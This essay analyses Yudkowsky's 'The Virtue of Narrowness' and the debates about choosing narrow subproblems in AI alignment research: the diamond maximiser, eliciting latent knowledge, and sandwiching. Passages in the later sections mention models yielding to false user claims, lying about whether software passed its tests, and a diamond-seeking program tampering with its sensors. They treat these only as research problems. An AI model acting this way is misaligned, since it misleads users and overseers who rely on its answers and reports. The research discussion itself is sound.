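# Yudkowsky's "The Virtue of Narrowness" as Advice for Alignment Research

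## What Yudkowsky meant by narrowness

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an artificial intelligence researcher who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published the short essay *The Virtue of Narrowness* on the group blog Overcoming Bias in August 2007. In it he defends precise words, detailed knowledge and claims that rule something out, and he mocks people who prefer sweeping comparisons.

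Yudkowsky also coined the term "friendly AI" for hypothetical superintelligent systems that reliably act on human values. Researchers now use the term "AI alignment" for the wider problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. One possible piece of advice for people entering the field is to work deeply on a single concrete subproblem, meaning a part or a simplified version of the alignment problem. Yudkowsky's essay doesn't discuss how to choose an alignment project, though its title sounds like an endorsement of that advice. "Narrow" can mean several things, some of which have little to do with choosing a project.

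### How the essay reached its present place

According to *In What Sense Is "Overcoming Bias" a Good Goal?* (2008), the welcome page of Overcoming Bias put the blog's question informally as "How can we obtain beliefs closer to reality?" Yudkowsky (2007) first published *The Virtue of Narrowness* there on 7 August, during a summer when he was posting almost daily. Its first readers met it among other posts about belief and evidence, including *Making Beliefs Pay Rent (in Anticipated Experiences)* (28 July), *Religion's Claim to be Non-Disprovable* (4 August) and *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* (12 August).

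Readers today usually find *The Virtue of Narrowness* alongside different posts than its first readers did. In February 2009 Yudkowsky launched LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI that grew out of Overcoming Bias, and his older posts are now there. The e-book *Rationality: From AI to Zombies* later collected 333 of them in 26 "sequences", sets of essays to read in order. *The Virtue of Narrowness* is in the sequence *Seeing with Fresh Eyes*, which is about getting yourself to think about something instead of stopping at the first thought that comes to mind. LessWrong now places the post directly after *Original Seeing*, in which a student learns to write by looking at a brick.

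*Original Seeing* and *The Virtue of Narrowness* probably became adjacent only in the revised edition of 2018. Yudkowsky posted *Original Seeing* on 14 October 2007, more than two months after *The Virtue of Narrowness*. In the e-book order that a LessWrong group followed in September 2015, in *Rationality reading group part I seeing with fresh eyes*, *Original Seeing* was number 92 and *The Virtue of Narrowness* number 95, with two posts about imagining the future and learning from fiction between them. MIRI's *Announcing a new edition of “Rationality”* (2018) mentions a fair number of essays added, removed or rearranged, but does not list *The Virtue of Narrowness* among them.

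The order affects how one reads the essay. Someone who reads it right after a story about choosing a topic will naturally take it as the moral of that story. Nobody could have read it that way in August 2007, and the posts around it suggested a different theme, the difference between beliefs that evidence can count against and those it cannot.

### The student and the brick

*Original Seeing* comes closest in the sequence to advice on how to choose a topic. Yudkowsky wrote only a few sentences of it. The rest is a passage from Robert Pirsig's *Zen and the Art of Motorcycle Maintenance* about a writing teacher in Bozeman, Montana.

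A student wants to write a 500-word essay about the United States. Her teacher suggests narrowing it down to Bozeman. She tries hard, but when the paper is due she has nothing. He tells her to narrow it down to the main street of Bozeman. She comes back before the next class in tears, still with nothing to say and unable to see why one street should be easier than the whole town. The teacher, furious, tells her that she is not looking. He sends her to write about the front of one building on the main street, the Opera House, starting with the upper left-hand brick. She sits in the hamburger stand across the street and writes about the first brick, then the second. By the third, she cannot stop writing. She hands in 5,000 words.

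The student's essay is about the front of the Opera House, and the brick is only where she starts. Narrowing her topic failed twice before it worked. She was still stuck after going from the United States to Bozeman, and then from Bozeman to its main street, although each topic was much smaller than the one before.

Pirsig explains that the student failed at first because she was trying to repeat things she had already heard, and she could not recall anything about Bozeman worth repeating. She had heard nothing about the upper left-hand brick, so she had to look at it. On this account, the small topic worked because it left her nothing to copy. If so, other ways of taking away the ready-made answer should also work, and a reader who commented on *Original Seeing* gave an example. The drawing teacher Betty Edwards had students who drew symbols they had practised instead of what was in front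 of them. When she gave them a picture upside down, they copied it accurately, even though it was no smaller than before.

The 2015 reading group summarized both posts with the same line, that precise concepts are one way to fight "cached" thoughts, the answers people pick up from others and repeat without examining them. This describes the essay fairly well but the student badly, because her trouble was that she had not gone and looked at Bozeman, not that her concept of it was imprecise.

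The story supports only the modest advice that a person with nothing to say about a large subject should examine a piece of it so small that no ready-made opinion about it exists. Pirsig's student never returns to her original subject, the United States, and Pirsig does not say whether writing 5,000 words about the front of a building would have helped her say anything about the country. This hardly matters for a student with a deadline, but it would matter to an alignment researcher, who usually studies a small piece because of the large problem it came from. The story is also weak evidence. Yudkowsky says "but either way, it's true", but he does not know whether it happened, and it concerns only one student.

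### The essay in order

*The Virtue of Narrowness* opens with the motto that what is true of one apple may not be true of another, so a person can say more about a single apple than about all the apples in the world. Yudkowsky had written the sentence a year earlier, under the virtue of precision in a list of twelve virtues of rational thinking.

Yudkowsky's next examples are people at work. A car mechanic knows a carburetor from a radiator and would not think of both as just "car parts". A hunter-gatherer can tell lions from panthers. A janitor knows which bottle is for windows and which is for floors, though a beginner might mix them up. Yudkowsky writes that people understand why such distinctions matter in their own trade, but outside it they often apply a word as broadly as they can. They would rather explain human thought in general than ask how people invent techniques for solving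 a Rubik's Cube. Much of this is sarcasm, and a reader who skims can take him to mean the opposite. When he asks whether it is not "more glorious, more wise, more impressive" to talk about all apples at once, he expects the answer no.

His next example is a person on a beach who picks out a few unusual pebbles from a million, calls them diamonds, and wonders what they have in common besides their glitter. Someone well-meaning then proposes calling more and more of the other pebbles diamonds too, since leaving them out seems elitist. Yudkowsky does not spell out the harm, but once every pebble is called a diamond, the word no longer distinguishes the few pebbles the first person wanted to understand.

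Yudkowsky argues that poetry needs precision, as science does. Comparing love to a flower is not enough, because jealous, unconsummated love differs from the love of a couple who have been married for decades. A poet who wants a flower for jealous love has to go into the garden and find one with a heady scent, a bright colour and thorns. The poet can still play with shades of meaning, but has to keep track of which ones.

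The longest example is the word "evolution". Yudkowsky writes that biologists may rightly confine themselves to the patterns of living creatures, while other people use the same word for the history of stars and the progress of technology. Natural selection among things that copy themselves produced the patterns of living creatures, stars have their structure by accident, and intelligent designers made technology. He imagines someone who applies what they think they know about biological evolution to technology because the word is the same, and who dismisses any objector as a pedant. His criticism of that person is fair, but it is a little unfair to astronomers. Sharing a word does harm only when someone draws an inference from it, and astronomers use "stellar evolution" in an older sense, gradual change over time, without borrowing conclusions from biology.

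After this Yudkowsky turns briefly from words to claims. He likens "everything is connected" to a graph with a line between every pair of points, writes that good hypotheses can explain only some possible outcomes, and defends Isaac Newton for explaining gravity without also explaining money or the circulation of the blood. He then quotes, and disagrees with, the claim in Plato's *Republic* that studying things we perceive with the senses can never make the soul look upwards. In his view, the Greeks who thought observation was beneath them made much the same mistake as people who now think narrow concepts are beneath them.

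AI appears only in the last lines, as a joke. Yudkowsky asks the reader not to get him started on people who call Wikipedia an "Artificial Intelligence", the invention of LSD a "Singularity", or corporations "superintelligent". By the Singularity, futurists usually mean the point at which machines smarter than humans begin to transform the world. A superintelligence, in the strict sense, is an intellect that far outperforms the best human minds in practically every field. A large company can do many things that no single employee could, but it does not meet that standard. Someone who says that superintelligence already exists because companies exist is using the word to mean something else. Yudkowsky's complaints are about vocabulary, and he does not say how anyone should do research on AI.

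### A word, a claim, a question, a career

"Narrow" can describe any of these four, and Yudkowsky gives them very unequal attention.

Most of the essay is about words. The scope of a word, claim or theory is the number of cases it covers, and a narrow word has a small scope. "Vehicle" has a wider scope than "bicycle" because it also covers buses and trucks. The passages about the mechanic, the pebbles, the flower and "evolution", as well as the closing joke, are all about words or categories that cover too much. Yudkowsky says directly near the end that rationalists and poets need "narrow words to express precise thoughts".

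A claim can also be narrow because it excludes many possible outcomes. "The train will come some time this morning" excludes little, while "The train will come at 9:14" excludes almost everything, and a passenger with a watch can easily show it to be wrong. Yudkowsky gave a numerical example in his earlier list of virtues, in which one person says that a quantity lies between 1 and 100 and another says that it lies between 40 and 50. Suppose everybody already knows that it is a whole number from 1 to 100. Then the first person has excluded nothing, and the second has excluded 89 of the 100 possible values. If the quantity turns out to be 42, both were right, but Yudkowsky values the second statement more because it was more useful and faced a stricter test. *The Virtue of Narrowness* gives this idea much less space than the one about words, but Yudkowsky clearly means it, and it fits the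 posts about evidence that he was writing that month.

A claim's scope and how much it excludes can vary separately. "Every train on this line leaves within a minute of its scheduled time" covers thousands of departures and excludes a great deal about each of them. "My train tomorrow may or may not be late" excludes nothing, even though it covers only one departure. Yudkowsky uses "narrow" for both small scope and high exclusion without distinguishing them, so his essay can praise narrowness and still use Newton's theory, which is wide in scope, as an example.

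Yudkowsky discusses questions only in passing. A narrow question is specific enough that a person can say what would count as an answer. The question of how people invent techniques for the Rubik's Cube is narrow, or nearly so, because a psychologist could watch people learn the puzzle and record what they try. It is much harder to say in advance what would count as an answer to how human thought works in general. Yudkowsky defends people who ask narrow questions against people who look down on them. He doesn't explain how to choose between narrow questions, and he doesn't claim that answering enough of them will answer a broad one.

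That leaves specialisation, a researcher's choice to know one area deeply instead of many areas moderately. The best evidence that Yudkowsky had this in mind is his remedy for empty comparisons, "specific knowledge and in-depth study", and his examples of people who are good at their trades. But he recommends in-depth study because someone who understands two things in detail can see how they differ, which requires studying both. His mechanic knows carburetors and radiators. Newton, whom he praises for a theory that kept to gravity, also did important work on light and later ran the Royal Mint. In Yudkowsky's list of virtues from the year before, scholarship comes right after precision, and under it he urges the reader to study many sciences until the gaps between them shrink.

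He evidently saw no conflict between narrow claims and broad study. A newcomer to alignment could follow the essay's advice while moving among five research areas, if they learned each well enough to use its terms exactly and make claims that could turn out false. A researcher who spent ten years on one subproblem would not be following it if their claims were too vague to rule anything out.

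## The arguments for narrowness and their limits

Yudkowsky argues for narrowness mostly through examples and sarcasm, but four of his points, about apples, graphs, hypotheses and Newton, are structured enough to test. Readers disputed most of them in the comments under *The Virtue of Narrowness*, and Yudkowsky answered some of the early objections.

### Apples

The motto about apples is a small piece of logic. List every statement that is true of one particular apple: it weighs 212 grams, it is red, it has a bruise near the stem, it grew on a tree. Then make a similar list for every other apple in the world. A statement is true of all apples only if it appears on every list, so the list for all apples is the intersection of the separate lists. If T(1) is the list for the first apple, T(2) the list for the second, and so on, then

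T(1) ∩ T(2) ∩ T(3) ∩ … ⊆ T(1).

Anything true of all apples, such as that they grow on trees, is also true of any one apple. But because apples differ, some facts about one apple, such as that it has a bruise or weighs 212 grams, aren't true of all apples.

A commenter whom Yudkowsky addresses as Robin, almost certainly the economist Robin Hanson, who wrote for the same blog, objected that the motto is false because a person can describe how a feature varies among all apples, as well as what is true of each one. For example, "Half of all apples weigh between 130 and 180 grams" is a statement about all apples, though it would make no sense to say it of one.

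Yudkowsky first replied that a distribution describing apples in general has higher entropy than an exact description of one apple, and so contains less information. Entropy measures the remaining uncertainty in bits. If 70% of apples are red and the rest green, someone who knows only this has about 0.88 bits of uncertainty about the colour of any given apple, while someone looking at an apple has none about the colour of that one. Hanson answered that this compares certain knowledge of one apple with uncertain knowledge of all of them. If both are described by probability distributions, the distribution over the features of every apple contains more information than the distribution over the features of one. For colours that vary independently, 1,000 apples give about 880 bits, compared with 0.88 for a single apple.

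Yudkowsky then clarified that he had meant that more propositions are true of one apple than of all apples, not that one apple contains more information than two apples described in full detail. On this reading he is right, and Hanson's distribution is not a counterexample, because it isn't a list of propositions true of every apple.

The point is correct but modest. A one-line comment, apparently from a different reader, points out that the distribution predicts future apples better, which is often what people want. A grower ordering boxes for next year's crop would learn much more from the range of weights in last year's crop than from one apple weighed to the milligram. The intersection argument shows that there is always more to say about one case than about what all cases share. It doesn't show that the additional truths are worth knowing, and many of them will be minor details, such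 as where an apple is bruised.

### Links between topics

Yudkowsky uses graphs to argue against people who see connections everywhere. A graph is a set of points with lines between some pairs of them, and its complement has lines only between the pairs that the original leaves unconnected. Anyone who has one can draw the other, so the two contain the same information. The graph with every possible line is the complement of the graph with no lines, so it contains no more information than that empty graph. Yudkowsky concludes that the graphs that matter are the ones with some of the possible lines but not all of them.

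Suppose there are ten topics, which form 45 pairs. Each pair is either linked or not, so there are 2⁴⁵, or about 35 trillion, possible graphs. Only one of these has all 45 links and only one has none, but about 4.1 trillion have exactly 22. Knowing that a graph has 45 links is therefore enough to identify it, but identifying a graph with 22 links takes about another 42 bits, the answers to 42 well-chosen yes-or-no questions.

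This doesn't quite establish Yudkowsky's conclusion. If all 35 trillion graphs seemed equally likely beforehand, learning that the full graph was correct would provide 45 bits, the same as learning that any other was. A biologist who tested ten proteins and found that every pair binds would have made a real discovery. The guru who announces that everything is connected has not tested any pairs, and uses "connected" so loosely that any pair would count. The problem is how the guru arrived at the full graph, since the graph itself can be informative.

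Two commenters pointed out that in graph theory "connected" usually means only that some path leads from any point to any other. Nine links can be enough to connect ten topics. Yudkowsky avoids the confusion by specifying a line between every two points. The weaker meaning wouldn't help the guru anyway. About 98% of the 35 trillion graphs are connected in that sense, so saying only that the topics are connected rules out almost nothing.

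Another reader made a better objection, that lines in Yudkowsky's graph are either present or absent, but topics can be related in many ways. One line between Wikipedia and artificial intelligence gives little information, while three lines, each describing a precise relationship, might give a lot. Suppose there are four kinds of link, such as "causes", "is part of", "uses the same mathematics as" and "competes with", and each pair of the ten topics has exactly one. Every such graph connects all the topics to each other, yet specifying one takes 90 bits, twice as many as specifying a graph whose lines are only present or absent. The reader agreed with Yudkowsky that the bare statement "everything is connected" is useless. The objection doesn't undermine Yudkowsky's remedy, detailed knowledge, but a person can use that knowledge to label lines with specific relationships as well as to erase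 them.

For a working researcher, the graph bears on where to spend time. A commenter whom another reader calls Scott, quite possibly the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, wrote that people constantly asked him whether quantum algorithms could have implications for biomechanical systems, or whether neural nets could shed light on P versus NP, the open question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Scott thought that part of succeeding as a researcher was working out what "isn't related to what else", and that Yudkowsky had put this clearly. Arithmetic supports him, since 100 topics form 4,950 pairs and a person can look into only a few of them.

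A reader called LP2 replied that a researcher might ask what biomechanical systems would be like if quantum algorithms governed them, without believing that they do, because a new angle can start a useful idea. LP2 added that the two might be related and that it was unwise to rule this out too soon. Someone else answered yes to both of the questions that annoyed Scott, because people who study neural nets have proved many theorems and some of those theorems might help. The question about neural nets does look less silly now that mathematicians use AI systems built on them, though the people asking probably didn't have this connection in mind.

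But "could" is a weak word, since "yes, it could" is a safe answer about nearly any two fields. Scott and LP2 are mostly talking about different stages of the work. Far-fetched comparisons are an easy way to get ideas, and an idea's source hardly matters. Before working on an idea for a year, though, a researcher should be able to name the result in one field that is supposed to be useful in the other.

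### Claims that can turn out wrong

The best argument in the essay is that good hypotheses can explain some outcomes and not others, though Yudkowsky gives it only a sentence. A hypothesis assigns a probability to each possible outcome, and these probabilities add up to 1, so assigning more to one outcome leaves less for the rest. When an outcome occurs, it is evidence for whichever hypothesis assigned it the higher probability.

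Suppose a parcel will arrive on one of six days, Monday to Saturday. A vague hypothesis assigns each day a probability of 1/6. A narrow one assigns 0.9 to Wednesday and 0.02 to each of the other days. If the parcel comes on Wednesday, the narrow hypothesis assigned that outcome 0.9 ÷ (1/6) = 5.4 times the probability that the vague one did. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely should now be about 84% confident in the narrow one. If the parcel comes on any other day, the ratio is 0.02 ÷ (1/6) = 0.12, and their confidence in the narrow hypothesis should fall to about 11%.

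The narrow hypothesis can gain a lot, but at greater risk. One success and one failure multiply to 5.4 × 0.12 = 0.65, which leaves it behind the vague hypothesis. Over many parcels, it comes out ahead only if more than about 56% arrive on Wednesday. Someone who knows the delivery company's habits should make the narrow prediction, because the vague one wastes that knowledge. But people who pick Wednesday because it sounds more rigorous than "some time this week" will usually do worse than if they had admitted they had no idea.

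One reader asked whether Yudkowsky's advice to erase lines from the graph was the same as Karl Popper's view that people can only prove a theory false. The two are close, but with probabilities, evidence can count for or against a theory by degrees. A Thursday delivery counts heavily against the narrow hypothesis without refuting it, since Thursday had a probability of 0.02 under that hypothesis rather than zero. A Wednesday delivery counts in its favour, whereas Popper held that successful predictions never make a theory more probable.

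Another reader worried that a person who studied only single apples, and never generalized, could predict nothing. Mathematics and science depend on generalizing. The reader suggested replacing Yudkowsky's advice with "do not generalize irresponsibly", meaning that people should look for patterns and then state them precisely enough to exclude some results. The parcel example is consistent with this. A hypothesis about every parcel the company delivers would have more chances to fail than one about a single parcel.

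### Newton and the Moon

Yudkowsky uses Newton to argue that leaving things out is not a defect in a theory, since even a great theory leaves most things out. This is fair, but it doesn't show that a theory gets better by covering less. Several readers also thought Newton was a strange choice of hero for an essay praising narrowness.

One of them wrote that Newton took a broad view compared with his predecessors, who believed that events on Earth and in the heavens must have different explanations. Newton's law covers both the apple and the Moon, and it can be used to calculate exactly how their accelerations should compare. The Moon is about 60 times as far from the centre of the Earth as an apple is, so if gravity weakens with the square of the distance, the Moon's acceleration should be 60² = 3,600 times smaller. An apple accelerates at 9.8 metres per second per second, so the Moon should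 accelerate towards the Earth at about 0.0027. Calculating the Moon's acceleration from the size of its orbit and the length of the month gives the same figure. The two results could easily have disagreed, since the predicted acceleration would have been 60 times larger if gravity weakened in simple proportion to distance.

majus, a software engineer who had studied astronomy, added examples from later physics. In Lagrangian mechanics a physicist describes a system with whatever coordinates are convenient, writes down its kinetic energy minus its potential energy, L, and gets the motion from one general equation:

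d/dt(∂L/∂v) = ∂L/∂q,

where q is a coordinate and v is how fast it changes. The same procedure works for a cylinder rolling down a ramp and for a satellite. For a solid cylinder that rolls without slipping down a 30-degree slope, it gives an acceleration of about 3.3 metres per second per second. Maxwell's equations likewise brought together separate laws about electric charges and about the magnetic fields around currents. majus wrote that physicists lost no precision by seeing that many apparently different problems were the same, and asked whether Yudkowsky was denigrating this kind of generalization or had some other kind in mind.

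Yudkowsky almost certainly had another kind of narrowness in mind. One reader defended the example of gravity by saying that Yudkowsky was praising a theory that explained a lot about some things and nothing of note about others. That is right, but the theory is good because it excludes so much, not because its scope is small. Extending the law of gravity from apples to the Moon made it exclude more, because it then ruled out every world in which the two fell according to different rules. "Everything is connected" also has a wide scope, but it excludes nothing. Yudkowsky dislikes it for that reason, though he blames its scope.

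The same distinction separates good comparisons between fields from the bad ones Yudkowsky mocks. majus also mentioned a researcher trained in physics who noticed that the internet's growth follows mathematics physicists use for particles called bosons, and that this helps explain why so many sites link to Google. If the equations carry over, a person can use them to predict something about the network and check the prediction. The person in his essay who reasons from the evolution of animals to the "evolution" of technology has only a shared word, and can't say what the comparison predicts.

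### Narrowing and broadening as tactics

A reader who agreed with majus proposed that people stop calling narrowness a virtue. The reader argued that narrowing a problem is a tactic that often works, and that a good teacher would present it together with broadening, which also often works. The skill is choosing between them, or noticing that one has failed and switching to the other. As examples of broadening, the reader said that the origin of humans becomes easier to explain as part of the origin of all species, and that Mary's illness may be easier to explain as one of twenty that began right after the company picnic.

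Mary's case reverses the argument about apples. A doctor who examines only Mary can learn many true things about her, such as what she ate, where she has travelled, and which of her children had a cold. The doctor should look at all twenty patients because far fewer things are true of all of them. If Mary ate eight dishes at the picnic and only two were eaten by everybody who fell ill, the other six are much less likely to be the cause. The doctor can then ask what the people who stayed well ate, and send the remaining suspect dishes to a laboratory. By then, broadening the investigation has narrowed the question.

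Other commenters thought the order was fixed. When someone who worked on statistical problems said it had helped to notice how nearly all of them were connected, one commenter replied that useful systems grow from the bottom up, as when Linnaeus studied many individual animals before classifying them. Someone who has never solved a statistical problem will certainly have trouble seeing what two of them have in common. But Mary's doctor doesn't need to finish with Mary before asking about the picnic, and waiting to ask would waste time.

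The proposal of paired tactics is sensible, but Yudkowsky could fairly object that "choose the right one" excludes nothing. The examples suggest slightly more definite guidance. When a single case fits too many explanations, as Mary's does, more cases will help eliminate some. When a person can't say what would count against their claim, or has nothing to say at all, like Pirsig's student, a smaller question is more likely to help.

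All of this is about scope. Exclusion has no comparable opposite tactic, because there is rarely a good reason to believe a claim that rules out less than the evidence does, so the case for narrowness is strongest there. But a newcomer who picks one alignment subproblem is making a choice about scope, and Yudkowsky's arguments don't settle whether that choice is a good one. That depends on how research on small problems has gone and whether the results helped with the larger one.

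## Narrow problems in alignment research

Alignment researchers often recommend working on small, concrete problems but rarely mention Yudkowsky's essay when they do. No well-known piece of career advice in the field appears to cite it.

### Who cites the essay

One post that does name the essay is *[SEQ RERUN] The Virtue of Narrowness*, from a LessWrong project whose members reread Yudkowsky's old posts in their original order. The post gives the essay's date and opens a thread for discussing it, right after the thread for *The Proper Use of Doubt*. It doesn't discuss how to choose a research problem.

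Newcomers to alignment may still come across the essay indirectly. At least one beginner's guide tells them to read all of Yudkowsky's sequences, saying he wrote them to teach future alignment researchers the thinking skills they would need. *The Virtue of Narrowness* is one of the few hundred posts in the sequences. But the guide doesn't use the essay to argue for specialising, and researchers who recommend narrow problems have their own reasons.

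### From the essay to the advice

Someone who wanted to turn the essay into career advice would have to argue roughly like this:

1. Detailed knowledge corrects vague comparisons.
2. People who discuss alignment rely heavily on vague comparisons.
3. A newcomer can gain detailed knowledge of one subproblem.
4. That knowledge transfers, meaning that it still helps once researchers take the rest of the alignment problem into account.

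So a newcomer should work deeply on one subproblem.

Yudkowsky argues for the claim about detailed knowledge, and his closing joke about "superintelligent" corporations hints that talk about AI needs such knowledge. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, a page on a website of explanations that Yudkowsky helped to build, is a good example. It takes the comparison he mocked and checks it one ability at a time. Boeing can design a far better passenger aircraft than any one of its engineers could, because thousands of people can work on different parts at once. But in 2010 a company the size of Microsoft would probably not have played Go much better than its strongest player, and would have lost to the world champion. Nor can a company think faster than its employees by hiring more of them. These checks turn "corporations are superintelligent" into a more useful statement about which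 tasks many people can share.

This supports the first two steps, but it fits badly with the conclusion. Correcting the comparison required some knowledge of companies, Go, aircraft design and the theory of intelligent agents. A researcher who had spent two years on one alignment subproblem would have been no better prepared to do it, because detailed knowledge helps correct a comparison only if it is about the things being compared.

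There is decent evidence that newcomers can learn a subproblem well. In *AGI safety career advice* (2023), the AI researcher Richard Ngo writes that people from physics and mathematics overestimate how much theory they need, and that first-year undergraduate mathematics is enough to start research on deep learning, the method behind current AI systems. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of what people can do.) Ngo also thinks it very plausible that a person with no background could, within six months, write something that advances knowledge of one governance topic.

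The advice depends on the claim about transfer, which is not in Yudkowsky's essay. His mechanic can use detailed knowledge of carburetors to repair a car because mechanics already know how a carburetor fits into the engine. Nobody has a working design for an aligned superintelligence, so nobody can be sure which parts it will have. A researcher could understand one candidate part perfectly and later learn that the finished design doesn't use it.

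### A question about honesty

Suppose a newcomer wants to "make AI honest". It is hard to say what would count as success, so the newcomer narrows the question to how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user asserts a wrong one.

The newcomer asks a model 200 factual questions, and it answers 160 correctly. After each correct answer, the newcomer replies with a confident false claim, for instance that Sydney is the capital of Australia. The model abandons its correct answer 30 times, a rate of 30 ÷ 160 = 18.75%. The calculation excludes the 40 questions the model got wrong, since it had no correct answer to abandon.

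This improves on "make AI honest" because a second researcher can repeat the test, and a prediction that a new training method will halve the rate rules out most possible results. With only 160 cases, the true rate for questions of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from about 13% to 26%, so the newcomer shouldn't rely on the decimal places.

A low reversal rate doesn't by itself show honesty, because a model that never changed its answers would score 0% and would also ignore users who were right. To detect this, the newcomer could go back to the 40 wrong answers, assert the correct one each time, and count how often the model accepts it. Some models might also change their answers after any challenge, so the newcomer should try a neutral "Are you sure?" as well. If that alone makes the model drop 10 of its 160 correct answers, the false claims account for at most about 20 of the 30 reversals.

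Even with those checks, the test can't show why the model gave way. A person who says "Sydney" to please a friend while still believing the answer is Canberra is being dishonest, but one whom the friend has persuaded is only mistaken. The 18.75% may include both kinds of case. It also doesn't measure lies that no user prompts, such as a false report about whether software passed its tests. The newcomer has learned something definite about how a model responds to pressure, which is probably part of honesty, but someone still has to show how large a part it is.

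Alignment researchers have narrowed their problem in other ways too. Some have simplified the goal an AI is supposed to pursue, some have looked for the hardest problem they could describe clearly, and others have practised on the models they already had.

### Diamonds

The diamond-maximiser problem, which Yudkowsky and others at MIRI discussed, simplifies the goal. The task is to write a program that would make as much diamond as possible if run on a computer with unlimited computing power. Human values are complicated and people disagree about them, whereas a diamond is a lot of carbon atoms, each bonded to four others. Assuming unlimited computing power removes the separate problem of making the program efficient.

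The remaining problem is surprisingly hard. The program's goal has to refer to diamonds in the outside world. If the goal were only for its sensors to report diamonds, the program could achieve it by tampering with the sensors. The program must also keep its goal when its picture of the world changes. If its designers define diamond in terms of atoms, and the program then discovers a deeper physics in which atoms are not basic objects, it needs some way to find the carbon in the new description. Researchers call this problem ontology identification. An ontology is the set of things that exist according to a description of the world.

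In 2022 the alignment researchers Alexander Turner and Quintin Pope objected to how people had approached such problems. Some of the work used AIXI-tl, a mathematical model of an ideal agent with limited running time and program length. Turner and Pope thought researchers had assumed the model was relevant. They saw no evidence for picking it, out of the many formal puzzles people could study, as a guide to real AI systems.

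A reader answered that a technique for making AIXI-tl value diamonds might well be adapted to other designs, and that sometimes a researcher just needs a formal model to play with, and any will do. A commenter, evidently one of the two authors, asked in reply what evidence had led anyone to AIXI-tl, or even to ontology identification. Both have a point. Playing with a model is a quick way to find out what a problem involves, and it is easy to see how a change of ontology could spoil a goal. But "might well be adapted" is the same sort of claim as saying that quantum algorithms could have implications for biology, and after a few years someone should be able to say what has been adapted.

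Turner and Pope did not object to diamonds as a goal. They hoped to understand alignment well enough to build an AI that produced diamonds, or one that pressed green buttons forever if they preferred. They wanted researchers to reach that understanding by studying people, who are generally intelligent and care about things outside their own heads. People come to care about such things all the time, so there must be an explanation of how it happens, whereas there may be no explanation of how an idealised agent could come to value diamonds.

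Another reader raised a transfer problem with their proposal too. People may care about each other partly because they have roughly equal power, and they often treat animals, which have much less, badly. Pope and Turner's side replied that some people do care a great deal about animals, and that the aerodynamics of birds also applies to aircraft that can lift a ton, though no bird can. On this view, researchers can't say whether the mechanism behind people's caring would work in a much more capable system until they know what it is. That is a good reason to investigate, but it is also a reason to be unsure of the result, and it would apply nearly as well to AIXI-tl.

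### Concrete difficulties

Another approach is to keep the full goal but work on a narrower obstacle. A researcher writing for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), almost certainly its founder Paul Christiano, defended this approach in a comment to Nate Soares of MIRI. Soares had warned of a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities suddenly extend far beyond its training while the methods that kept it aligned stop working. Christiano found the warning too vague to guide research. He recommended identifying "the hardest concrete difficulties we can understand" and trying to make progress on those, even when none of them is the whole problem.

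ARC was then working on eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. The aim is to train a "reporter", a component that truthfully answers questions about the information stored in a model, including what the model's ordinary output doesn't reveal. A working reporter would settle whether a model that outputs "Sydney" still has "Canberra" stored somewhere, which the honesty test left open.

Christiano describes ARC's daily work as a cycle. The researchers write down one specific way an AI could become capable far outside its training, such as by carrying out longer chains of valid logical deduction or by continuing to learn through trial and error after its release. They ask whether a proposed alignment method would still work in that case, and add any gap to a list. They then concentrate on the gaps that known techniques seem least likely to fix, and look for either a new technique or a general reason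 why none could exist.

Suppose the proposal is to update the reporter every time training changes the model. If the model has learned to run its own search for hypotheses that fit its data, it may gain knowledge through that search without any further training step, and the reporter could fall behind. This problem is specific enough for a researcher to work on. Christiano thought that aligning such an internal search looked much like aligning the training process outside it, with some extra complications, and he saw no reason to think it impossible.

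A critic replied that the approach assumes that finding an accurate, concrete version of the problem is not the hard part. If it is, people who work only on what they can already state will fail, however well they work. The critic added that researchers repeatedly notice similar bottlenecks before they can define them, and that ignoring these bottlenecks is like refusing to form any opinion about an updated vaccine until the last clinical trial ends.

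Christiano answered that a difficulty can be concrete without being formal. It counts as concrete if a person can give examples of it and explain how it defeats particular approaches, and would change their mind if it didn't appear where they expected. He agreed that a theme running through many failures deserves attention, but he didn't think the sharp left turn was one, because existing proposals failed in much more basic ways before they reached that point.

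This seems right about what should persuade other people, but perhaps too strict about what a researcher may spend a month thinking about, since a vague worry can be correct. Still, ARC's method gives a better reason to expect transfer than the diamond problem does. Every difficulty on the list began as a way for an alignment proposal to fail, so a solution is useful from the start. Solving everything on the list would not prove that the list was complete, and Christiano acknowledges that researchers can't anticipate every problem.

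### Practising on GPT-3

In March 2021 Ajeya Cotra, who worked at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, published *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*. "Narrowly" describes the models, which are better than the people supervising them at some particular task. Cotra proposed that researchers start practising on such models immediately. Yudkowsky and Evan Hubinger, both then at MIRI, were among those who commented on a draft.

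Cotra's example was GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time. It was trained on a vast amount of text about illness and was probably capable of giving better health advice than strangers on Reddit. But it had learned to continue text, so a person who described their symptoms might get an imitation of a random internet user. Cotra wanted to find ways to get the best advice the model could give.

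She excluded tasks that a computer can score. AlphaGo Zero plays Go better than any person, but its designers could train it on wins and losses without judging its moves. Health advice has no such score. If people train a model on their own ratings, it may learn to give advice that they like, and they may not recognise advice better than their own.

Cotra suggested a way to test whether a method works, which became known as sandwiching. The model's abilities lie between those of two groups of people, such as patients and doctors. The patients try to get good advice from the model without the doctors' help, and the doctors then judge the advice. Researchers can measure how well people supervise a model that knows more than they do, because somebody else knows the answers.

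Cotra argued explicitly that lessons from narrow problems would carry over to larger ones. In her view, people will eventually need to supervise systems more capable than nearly everyone at nearly everything, and getting good medical advice from GPT-3 is a small version of that task. She thought this gave her proposal advantages over conceptual work and over demonstrations in small artificial settings, though some readers thought she undervalued toy models.

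One reader objected that the small version might be too easy. An engineer could train GPT-3 on a large collection of expert medical advice, which would improve its answers without teaching anyone how to supervise a system that knows more than the experts. Cotra agreed that the experts' data had to stay out of training. Another reader thought the problem was old and hard, and gave the example of a business owner who hires a lawyer to write a contract. The owner knows what the business needs but can't judge the legal text, and even after centuries of such arrangements, an owner who is also a lawyer would usually get a better contract. Cotra replied that trying to solve such cases might produce the missing ideas.

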